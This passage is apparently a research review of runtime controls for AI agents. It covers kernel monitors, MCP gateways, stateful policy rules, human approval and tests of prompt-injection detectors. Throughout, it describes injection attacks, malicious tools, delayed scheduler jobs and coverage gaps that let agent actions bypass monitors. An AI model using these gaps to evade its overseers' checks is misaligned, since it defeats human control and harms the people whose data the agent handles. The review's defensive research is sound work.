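The researchers then built all eight placements and used an agent harness called Pi to run 15 actions on each. The software replayed prepared decisions, without a language model, so that every run performed the same actions. Before each run, it sent one action that the control had to refuse, because a control that was still starting up would otherwise look like one the agent had bypassed. It then compared the control's log with the record from Tracee, a kernel sensor. When a control reported a refusal, the software confirmed that the kernel record showed no sign of the action.

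Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, made over HTTP or to a local tool server. The other eight were direct network connections, file writes, process starts and attempts to read credentials. The basic gateway, from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, recorded decisions only for the HTTP tool calls. Adding a network filter stopped both direct connections, as the kernel record confirmed. The basic gateway produced the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw.

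The monitor tested in the kernel was ActPlane, a research system that compiles rules about an agent's behavior into small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. It checked seven actions and missed eight. The combination of gateway and harness permissions also checked seven and missed eight, but it missed almost exactly the actions that ActPlane checked.

| Actions in the workload | Gateway plus harness permissions | ActPlane in the kernel |
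|---|---|---|
| 7 tool calls | 7 checked | 7 bypassed |
| 2 direct network connections | 2 bypassed | 1 checked, 1 bypassed |
| 6 file writes, process starts and credential reads | 6 bypassed | 6 checked |

Together, they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. The exception is a network connection that falls into a documented gap in ActPlane's coverage.

ActPlane, a kernel control, missed every tool call, even though the derivation found nearly everything to be visible from the kernel. A tool call leaves the harness as data on a network connection or in a channel between two processes, and the kernel handles both. But a kernel control can only evaluate events at the points where its developers have attached a program, and ActPlane's programs didn't cover these channels. Even if they had, the kernel record wouldn't have identified the tool. The 13 paths are the most a kernel control could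 see, and a buyer would need to know how many of them a given product covers.

ActPlane was also hard to run. Its programs loaded on only one of the three Linux kernels that the researchers tried. On that kernel, it ran in a mode meant to kill a process after an operation instead of blocking the operation in advance.

The runs leave much of the derivation untested. They covered four of the 15 paths and only one of the five gaps outside the kernel, direct operations by the harness. The other four gaps and all the conditional outcomes rest on reasoning about the designs. The researchers ran only a few controls and none of the commercial products compared earlier. They classified dozens of other systems, mostly from documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel control the researchers could use for the test.

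### How ActPlane did in its developers' tests

ActPlane looks much better in its developers' own evaluation. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 38 rules from real coding projects, such as a requirement to run the tests before committing code. They had an agent prepare 190 work sessions, of which 114 broke a rule. Some broke it openly through a tool call, and others broke it inside a script or program that looked harmless.

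ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three controls that examine tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of the hidden violations. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in fewer of the 76 sessions that followed the rules (18, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three), so its higher detection rate didn't come from intervening more readily.

These results are compatible with the guardscope run because the two teams measured different things. Zheng and colleagues tested whether ActPlane detected a forbidden effect on the machine, however the agent caused it. Toyoda and colleagues counted each tool call as an action and recorded whether the control evaluated it. A kernel control can miss a tool call but still detect the program the tool starts.

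ActPlane can't do this when the effect happens somewhere else. In a second test, with 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 when no control was in place. ActPlane stopped 78 of those. The 28 it missed included harmful messages, harmful text inside files, and changes in a separate service, such as an edit to a database. The support-agent attack would probably be missed too, because the agent's database and email tools run on remote servers.

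An operating system designed for agents can have gaps too. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental system that puts an MCP gateway in the kernel, where an agent can't disable it as it might disable a library in its own process. The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway covered all of 123 paths. For the revision, Son rebuilt the test and counted 59 paths. The gateway handled all 20 registered tools, but six paths to files or other resources had no check. These gaps remained even though Son designed both the operating system and the gateway, so a company that adds a control to ordinary Linux machines should expect gaps too.

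### One file read, recorded in three places

A company needs to place a control where the control can see the agent's actions and get enough information to judge them. Toyoda and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with an agent that reads a file called `/data/r.txt`.

| Where the monitor sits | What it can inspect | What it lacks | Unrelated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A request for the tool `read_file` with the path `/data/r.txt`, plus the message headers | The harness's session context | Few |
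| Harness hook | The same tool name and path, with the session and the turn in which the model asked | Operations outside the harness's tool calls | Few |
| Kernel sensor | An operation that opens `/data/r.txt`, with the process responsible and its parent | The tool, the session and the file's contents | Many, from every program on the machine |

The kernel record would look much the same whether the agent opened the file because the user asked for it or because of a sentence in a web page. A backup program that opened the file would leave a similar entry. The harness's record distinguishes these cases far better, but it doesn't show when a program keeps running after its tool call has ended and then reads the file.

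Monitors that capture more of an agent's actions tend to capture less about their purpose. Every program on a machine needs the kernel to open a file or a connection, so the kernel handles nearly everything, but these operations don't have to include a reason. Only the harness and the model's provider routinely handle the user's request in readable form.

If the support agent's three tools are on remote servers that it reaches through a gateway, the gateway checks the ticket, the query and the email, including the customer numbers and the recipient. Even the most basic gateway covers these calls, so if a product let the email through, the failure would be in detection rather than coverage. Gaps in coverage matter more for coding agents, which start programs and change files on the machine where they run.

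### Joining the text to the kernel record

A monitor can cover a wide range of agent actions and also show what they mean by matching records from two places. Researchers describe this method in more detail than vendors do.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tool by some of ActPlane's developers. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small, pre-checked programs into the kernel and run them when a chosen event occurs. One program attaches to the agent's encryption library and copies each message to the model just before it is encrypted and each reply just after it is decrypted, so the agent's code needs no changes. Another records when the agent, or any process descended from it, starts a process, opens a file or makes a connection.

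AgentSight matches the two streams in three ways:

- It follows the family tree of processes, so that a program started by a shell still counts as the agent's.
- It looks for operations within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response.
- It compares file names, web addresses and commands in the response with those in the kernel record.

A second language model then reads the combined trace and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task. In the developers' test, the agent's task was to build a program. The program's README directed it to a web page whose hidden text led the agent to send a system file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model reported an attack with high confidence.

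This shows that the matching can work, but one attack with no comparable harmless sessions isn't enough to estimate a detection rate or a false-positive rate. The attack was also fairly easy to judge, since building a program doesn't require sending a list of user accounts to a stranger. Monitoring slowed three ordinary coding jobs by an average of 2.9%.

AgentSight's matching relies on actions happening soon after the model's response and within the agent's process tree. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) considers an agent that uses the system's scheduler to run a malicious job an hour later. By then the agent may have exited, and the job's process descends from the scheduler, so neither timing nor process ancestry connects it to the original exchange.

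AgentLoupe instead gives each exchange with the model a numbered label. A process passes its label to the processes it starts and the files it writes, and a process that later opens one of those files receives the label too. In the scheduler example, this linked the delayed connection to the exchange that had caused it. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would have failed in this example, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. A widely used file could easily spread a label to many unrelated programs, and they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or go missing. AgentLoupe slowed jobs by an average of 4.5% to 8.0%, depending on the job.

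*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also marks processes and files, but leaves out the model's text. It can connect a program to an agent through a file the agent wrote earlier. It can't show what the agent was trying to do, and its developers don't claim that it can. It also marks a parent process when a marked child process ends, whether or not any data passed between them. This helps investigators follow a trail, but a mark alone would be a poor reason to block anything.

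### How many events each action produces

Matching is harder when one action produces many kernel events. Sysdig, for example, reports about seven processes for each logged action, though the ratio must vary a lot with the kind of work. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane's speed with a recorded coding session in which 68 tool actions started only 20 command shells, but a shell can start further programs. Bao and colleagues logged 165 events over five exchanges with a model in their scheduler example, but they counted file and network operations as well as processes. We therefore can't use either study's numbers to check Sysdig's.

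If the figure is roughly right, it affects the cost of false alarms. Suppose a monitor judges each process separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a harmless action with seven processes is

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%

The errors probably aren't independent, since a detector would tend to make similar mistakes on similar processes, so the real increase would be smaller. A monitor that grouped the seven processes correctly and judged them once could avoid most of it.

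### Judging kernel events with the task in view

The systems that join text to kernel events mostly do so after the events have happened. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) joins them earlier, by pausing a program's requests to the kernel before the kernel carries them out. Preset rules decide the routine requests, and a language model decides the rest using the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call. The model assesses how necessary the operation is for the task and how safe it is, and requires more certainty about safety when the operation seems unnecessary.

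In one test attack, a tool checks a code change as advertised but also deletes a system file. The tool call and its result look normal, so two monitors that examined only the agent's text and tool calls let it through. A third monitor avoided the attack only because it had refused 31 of 39 harmless tool calls, so the agent never reached the tool. A monitor that watched events on the machine recognized the deletion and killed the process, but only after the file was gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run.

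Joos and Pradel tried 340 attacks, combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them: injected instructions, malicious tools, malicious scripts already on the machine, and poisoned code repositories. Of these, 338 succeeded without protection and 36 with AgentBouncer. The agent solved about as many ordinary coding tasks as before, 72.9% against 71.5%. On average, each task took 47 seconds longer and cost about a third of a cent more.

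This is good evidence that context makes kernel records more useful, at least on a developer's machine, where many attacks end in an operation that the task clearly doesn't need.

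## Policy rules for MCP and other tool calls

Once a monitor can see an agent's actions, ordinary code can apply policy rules to allow or block them. The code doesn't need to determine whether a ticket or web page contains an attack, which makes rules attractive against attacks that consist only of text. However, a hijacked agent can still do anything the rules permit.

### Checks at each MCP stage

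A gateway can block an agent from connecting to any server that isn't on an allowlist. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) recommends a private registry, because the public one only requires publishers to prove that they own a code repository or a web domain. Before a server enters the private registry, the company reviews its code, scans it for malware and pins the version that employees may run. Each update goes through the same review. This works best for servers that the company runs itself, since the owner of a remote server can change its code without sending anyone a new version.

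When a server lists its tools, a scanner can check their descriptions for hidden instructions. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys scanners that match known patterns, use trained classifiers or query a language model. Pattern matching fails when the attacker uses new wording, and the other two methods depend on judging what the text means.

An alert for changed descriptions avoids that problem. The gateway can store a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and argument schema when an administrator approves it. If the fingerprint later differs, the gateway blocks the tool until someone reviews it again. The alert will also fire when the server's author corrects a spelling mistake, and it will miss a server that changes its behavior but keeps its description. Errico and colleagues cite an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark. In September 2025, that server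 began secretly copying every message to an outsider. There is little evidence on how well change alerts work. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) compared three MCP security benchmarks and found that none fully covered changes made after approval.

Servers can also add new tools, and most host programs make them available to the agent automatically. GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files. Errico and colleagues recommend allowing only the tools each role needs and showing a notice when the gateway blocks an unapproved tool.

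Sorting tools into categories automatically is faster than doing it by hand but introduces mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label tools from their descriptions and compared its labels with those of human annotators. Under the model's labels, a rule banning one category of action, such as deletion, would have let through 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it.

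A rule can check the arguments when the agent calls a tool, which is much easier if the tool is narrow. For example, Snowflake's official MCP server has a tool that accepts any database query, so a rule would have to determine what each query does. If the support agent instead had a `get_orders` tool that accepted one customer number, a rule would only have to check that the number belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket.

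The gateway can also remove card numbers, passwords and access keys from a result before the model reads it. The support agent works with contact details and order histories, so redaction would have to leave those in. Rate limits cap the number of calls per user or per tool, so they do little against an attack that needs only a few lookups.

The bad ticket passes all of these checks unless the company has a rule about customer numbers. The server is on the allowlist, its descriptions haven't changed and every argument is valid. The harm comes from a lookup followed by an email, so the monitor needs a rule that covers the two calls together.

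### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A stateful rule takes account of what the agent has already done. The usual formal model is a security automaton, which has five parts:

M = (Q, q₀, A, δ, E)

- Q is a finite set of states, and q₀ is the starting state.
- A is the set of actions that the monitor can check.
- δ: Q × A → Q is the transition function, which gives the next state after an action.
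- E: Q × A → {allow, hold, block} is the enforcement function, which gives the decision on a requested action.

When the agent requests action *a* in state *q*, the monitor looks up E(*q*, *a*). If the decision is "allow", or if it is "hold" and a reviewer approves, the action runs and the state becomes δ(*q*, *a*). Otherwise the action doesn't run and the state stays the same. A rule that ignores history is a security automaton with only one state.

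Suppose the company wants to hold any email to an outside domain once the support agent has read a customer record. All its customers are outside the company, so this rule would hold almost every useful reply. A more practical version exempts the registered address of the customer who wrote the ticket. It needs two states, "clean" and "record read", and starts in "clean".

| State | Requested action | Decision | Next state |
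|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Read the ticket, or send any email | Allow | Clean |
| Clean | Query the customer database | Allow | Record read |
| Record read | Read the ticket, or query the database again | Allow | Record read |
| Record read | Email a colleague or the ticket writer's registered address | Allow | Record read |
| Record read | Email any other address | Hold | Record read |
| Either | Start a new ticket with an empty prompt | Allow | Clean |

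When the agent processes the bad ticket, it queries the database for five customers, which changes the state to "record read". It then tries to send an email to the attacker's address. The monitor holds the email for review, and the attack fails if the reviewer rejects it.

The accountant's ticket leads to the same hold, so a customer who needs an order history sent before a tax deadline has to wait for a reviewer, even though the request is legitimate.

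The rule fails if the attacker is a customer and the agent puts other people's records in a reply, because the monitor allows email to a registered address. The company could add a third state for having read someone else's record, but only if the monitor can identify whose record the database returned. The rule could also fail because the state resets to "clean" between tickets, and an agent that keeps notes could carry a record into the next one.

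According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most rule-based defenses for agents check each call or prompt separately, even though an injected instruction can cause harm through a series of ordinary calls. *Tether* (2026) describes a stateful alternative for coding agents. The system runs each proposed action in a disposable sandbox, infers what the action does from its system calls, and then applies the developers' rules. These rules are written in Lean, a language with machine-checked proofs, so developers can prove that a policy never permits network access after the agent has read a file marked as sensitive, though the proof doesn't cover whether they marked the right files.

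### Why a rule need not recognize the attack

The support agent's rule depends on the tool, the recipient and whether the agent has already read a record. The monitor would hold an email to an unknown address after a lookup, regardless of the ticket's wording or language. This assumes that the email passes through the monitor, and not every action an agent can take does.

An attacker can get past a detector by rephrasing a request, but getting past a policy rule requires finding a harmful action that the rule permits. Such actions are easier to find when the agent has broad permissions, so most research on policy rules is about keeping permissions narrow without blocking useful work.

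### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

A company can't write a separate policy by hand for every task its agents might perform. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the policies and ordinary code to enforce them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to `alice`. The code checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks the call if none applies. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can continue the rest of the job.

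The model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have written. Later the agent may discover that it needs more, such as when a to-do list mentions another tool. The model then proposes a new policy P′, and a program called an SMT solver compares it with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

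A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The model can remove permissions freely, but a person or a preset rule must approve any new ones. Injected text might lead the model to propose a dangerous permission, but it can't make the solver classify that permission as a restriction.

This works best when the request sets limits. If a user asks for a summary of unread email, the first policy doesn't need to allow sending email. But "Resolve open tickets" doesn't limit who can receive email. If the support agent's first policy allowed any recipient, the attack would go through, and if it allowed none, the approver would have to distinguish the attacker's address from the accountant's.

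### AIRGuard's tracking of authority and trust

Progent checks the value of an argument but doesn't track where the value came from. *ActGov* (2026) points out that the same argument can be harmless when the user supplies it and malicious when the agent takes it from an untrusted email.

The monitor in *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tracks trust and authority separately. Trust is how much confidence to place in a source, such as a popular software package or an unknown web page. Authority is permission to act, and it can come only from the user's task, a protected policy or explicit consent. For example, an instruction on a web page to send reports to a certain address doesn't authorize the agent to send them. Each grant of authority specifies who issued it, who may use it, what it covers and when it expires.

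For each call, AIRGuard identifies the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that prompted it. It then checks whether a grant covers the action, and it estimates the risk. It can allow the call, ask the user, run the call in a sandbox or block it. A high risk estimate can make the response stricter, but a low one can't authorize an action that no grant covers. AIRGuard also keeps a history, so it can react when the agent reads a secret and then sends data over the network.

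AIRGuard should stop the attack on the support agent because a ticket can't authorize an email to a stranger. It should stop the accountant's request for the same reason, unless the company's policy lets customers send their own records elsewhere. The company would have to write that exception and give the monitor a way to check whose records are in the email.

Parts of AIRGuard also depend on judging which source prompted a call and how risky the action is, so it is less predictable than Progent's matching of tool names and arguments.

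### What the tests found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading injected instructions. ASB covers ten kinds of agent. Qin and colleagues used AgentTrap, with 91 attacks and 50 harmless tasks, and DTAP-150, with 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks in fields such as finance and law. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the defense, then with it.

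| Defense and benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| AIRGuard, AgentTrap | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| AIRGuard, AgentTrap | GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |
| AIRGuard, DTAP-150 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
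| AIRGuard, DTAP-150 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |

The table shows that limits on actions can prevent most of the attacks in these tests, though they sometimes also prevent a lot of useful work. The benchmarks differ too much to show which defense is better.

Progent's results come from a setup that automatically approved every new permission. Careful review therefore didn't contribute to them, and they show that GPT-4o wrote good policies for these tasks. The first policy, without any updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero when a reviewer rejected inappropriate permissions.

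Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They state that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, so the 1.0% figure excludes an important kind of attack. The ASB result also varies between research teams. *DRIFT* (2025), which introduces a competing defense, reports 15.8% attack success for Progent and 4.8% for DRIFT. The paper may have used a different version or setup.

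Qin and colleagues also put AIRGuard's policy in the prompt of an agent running GPT-5.4-mini, without enforcing it. Attack success on DTAP-150 fell only from 22% to 17%. Enforcing the policy reduced attack success to 4%, but the agent completed 75% of harmless tasks instead of 86%. This is good evidence for enforcing rules outside the model.

In AgentTrap tests with two GPT models, 17 attacks succeeded despite AIRGuard. In 11 of them, AIRGuard didn't recognize the decisive action as dangerous. Judging actions can therefore run into the same recognition problem as judging instructions. AIRGuard also stopped some attacks partly by luck. In one case, it denied a routine request to read a list of vendors, which disrupted the attack.

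### Testing against an attacker who knows the rules

The main results above come from fixed sets of attacks. A real attacker may know which defense a company uses and try to work around it. Several detectors that did well on fixed tests failed when researchers tailored attacks to them. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing action-level defenses against attackers who know the policy, and in June 2026 they reported a first run on Progent.

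They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo areas and combined them with every injected goal. They tried a standard attack with and without Progent, then an attack written with Progent in mind, and repeated the whole study three times.

| Result | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
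|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success in banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success in Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success in office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean task completion under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that tailoring it to Progent made it less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. Shi and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the agent, had also found that adaptive attacks made little difference.

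The run covered only one defense, one weak model and one attack template. The office tasks provided no evidence about Progent because the attacks failed even without it. Narisetty and colleagues didn't use automated optimization to strengthen the attack. They also didn't try an attack that uses only actions the policy permits, which Progent's design can't stop.

The defense reduced task completion by about two-fifths and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable loss, perhaps because GPT-4o writes better policies than a 7-billion-parameter model.

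### Limited permissions and open-ended work

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, makes the general case for rules outside the model. The researchers argue that an agent's harness shouldn't assume the model is well behaved, just as an operating system doesn't assume this of the programs it runs. Attackers have repeatedly got past models trained to separate instructions from data. A better model reduces the number of bad requests but shouldn't be the only barrier.

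Least privilege, an old security principle, means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. Complete mediation, another old principle, means checking every request, with no way to bypass the check. Explicit rules are also practical because people can read them, software can check them against a specification, and removing a permission never makes a new action possible.

For the support agent, least privilege could work better than any detector. If the database tool itself identified who wrote the ticket and returned only that customer's records, instructions in a ticket could not make it return anyone else's. The company would lose little, because answering a ticket rarely requires another customer's order history.

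The main objection, which the researchers acknowledge, is that many jobs don't have such clear limits. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets a new task each time and often learns what the task requires only while doing it. Instructions such as "don't share sensitive data" are also hard to write as formal rules because their meaning depends on context. A language model can translate such instructions into rules, as in Progent, but there is no proof that the rules match what the user meant.

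Tests on open-ended tasks support this objection. CaMeL is a defense that turns the user's request into a program and tracks data as the program runs. Narisetty and colleagues cite a result in which it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended work, *DRIFT* reports that CaMeL completed no tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, notes that agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which greatly reduced task completion. Some of those tasks might have succeeded with a real user to answer, but that user would have been interrupted often.

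Rules can sometimes help an agent finish more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on arguments and database contents did so by blocking actions that would have corrupted data the agent needed later. This suggests that rules work best where a company can say exactly what a valid action looks like. The support agent's company can do that more easily for database lookups than for email recipients.

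### How often people must approve

Companies can deal with unclear cases by holding them for a person. The rule then stops an attack only if the person refuses:

P(attack stopped) = P(action held) × P(reviewer refuses, given a hold)

A rule that holds every attack makes the first factor 1. The second factor can be much lower.

Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those a model had flagged, and the third wrote its own rules in advance.

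| Group | Approval requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviewed first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules did worst, though the difference from the model-review group wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Writing mostly "ask" rules leaves most decisions for later, so they still had to judge most unrequested actions as they came up, and they approved 67% of the ones they saw. The study used a scripted assistant and no attacker, so it doesn't measure how well people refuse an attacker's requests.

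Developers approve even more. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a more direct test by Anthropic, described by the website Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting the classifier, so it had an interest in this result. If reviewers of the support agent's email did equally badly, a rule that held every attack for review would stop only about one in seven.

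Some users turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. A product that learns new permissions from past approvals could therefore learn the wrong ones.

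*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. This way of supervising may work for a developer who is watching the screen and can undo a bad edit. It wouldn't help much with the support agent, because nobody can recall an email after it has left the company.

Several designs reduce the number of approval requests. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates (not 6% of tasks) on AgentDojo. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan, and others that work freely inside a sandbox and ask only before leaving it. Sandboxes need maintenance too, since each new capability requires its own configuration, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out.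 *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests saving the strongest warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. The support agent would then run lookups without approval and ask a person only about the few emails that would send a customer's records to a new address.

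## Tests of detectors for injected instructions

Policy rules can't stop an attack that stays within an agent's permissions, but a detector might, because it judges the text of a tool result before the agent reads it. If a detector reliably recognized the malicious support ticket, the company wouldn't need a rule about customer numbers or a person to review outgoing email. Researchers have tested many detectors, and the scores vary greatly depending on the kind of text used in the test and how many false alarms the researchers accept.

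### From a tool result to a decision

Most detectors are small language models that their developers have trained on examples of injected and harmless text. When a tool returns a result, the monitor handles it in this order:

1. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many detectors read at most 512 tokens at a time, so the monitor either cuts off the rest of a long result or scores it in sections and keeps the highest score.
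2. It runs the detector, which outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the text looks more like an injection.
3. It compares *s* with a threshold *t*. If *s* ≥ *t*, the monitor flags the result and either drops it or stops the task.

The default threshold is usually 0.5. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through.

A detector's score isn't the probability that a text is an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a banking tool that returns a one-line message confirming a new password. PIGuard, a detector from 2025, gives this harmless message a score of 1.00. Raising the threshold can hardly fix that mistake, because a threshold high enough to let the message through would also let through almost everything else.

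Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

PIGuard's AUROC on results from AgentDojo is 0.83. At the default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the attacks but also flags 20.0% of the harmless results. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the attacks. AUROC gives weight to thresholds that no company could use, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most attacks at a usable threshold.

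### What a 1% false-positive rate means

Accuracy can also hide too many false positives, as it did in Lasso's 98.6% figure. Liu therefore compares detectors by the share of attacks they catch at a false-positive rate of 1%, though even that rate would be too high for most companies.

Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool results, of which 100 contain an injection. Its detector matches the study's best AgentDojo result, catching 82.2% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

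true alarms = 100 × 0.822 ≈ 82

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one alarm in 123 would be real. If analysts spent two minutes on each alarm, they would need 336 hours to find the 82 attacks. If attacks were more common, with an injection in one result out of 100, about 45% of the alarms would be real.

False alarms add up over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results and its errors are independent, it has about a 3% chance of interrupting a harmless task with three or four tool results, which is typical of AgentDojo. For a harmless coding job with 100 results, the chance is 63%.

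In the million-result example, if the detection rate stayed the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half of the alarms to be real. Public benchmarks are too small to show that any detector is this good. Horizon-Labs, the detector with the 82.2% result, flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo results at its default threshold, but a detector whose actual false-positive rate was 0.9% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. To show with similar confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.008%, a tester would have to run the detector on about 36,500 harmless results without a false alarm.

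### Fifteen detectors on agents' own tool results

Liu tested 15 publicly downloadable detectors dating from 2023 to 2026, some of which require accepting a license. The study also included two general-purpose language models used as judges, but none of the commercial products compared earlier.

The test needed tool results that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline, both come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 results from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

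Liu created the attacks by planting text in the benchmarks' data, then ran the same calls again and labeled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version. A first attempt used the simpler method of searching results for the planted text, but AgentDojo reformats long text, so for one of the attacks the search labeled every injected result as harmless. In τ-bench, Liu planted the text in product names, which a marketplace seller could control.

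The third benchmark, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Unlike the other two, it doesn't reproduce the structured records that an agent's tools return.

In the table, the false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. The detection columns use a separate threshold for each benchmark, set to give a 1% false-positive rate on that benchmark. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its harmless results.

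| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
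| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard. PIGuard would stop three-fifths of the AgentDojo tasks at its default threshold and miss nearly every attack at a stricter one. A company could realistically make this mistake, because Liu cites a 2025 comparison in which Mozilla.ai used BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively.

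Liu measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree in ranking the detectors, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only 15 detectors, a correlation of 0.28 could easily be due to chance, but a moderate relationship is also possible.

False alarm rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. They are also easy to measure, because a company can run a detector on its own agents' past tool results without inventing any attacks. Testing on ordinary prose instead can greatly understate false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo results and 66.9% of τ-bench results.

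The detection figures are less precise than they look. Liu's counts imply that the 585 harmless results used for the AgentDojo column are 195 results counted three times, once for each attack wording. The 1% threshold therefore depends on the one or two harmless results with the highest scores. For the judge based on Llama 3.1, which caught 55.3% of the attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Chance could explain the order of Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and Prismor, but the gap between Horizon-Labs and PIGuard is far too large for that.

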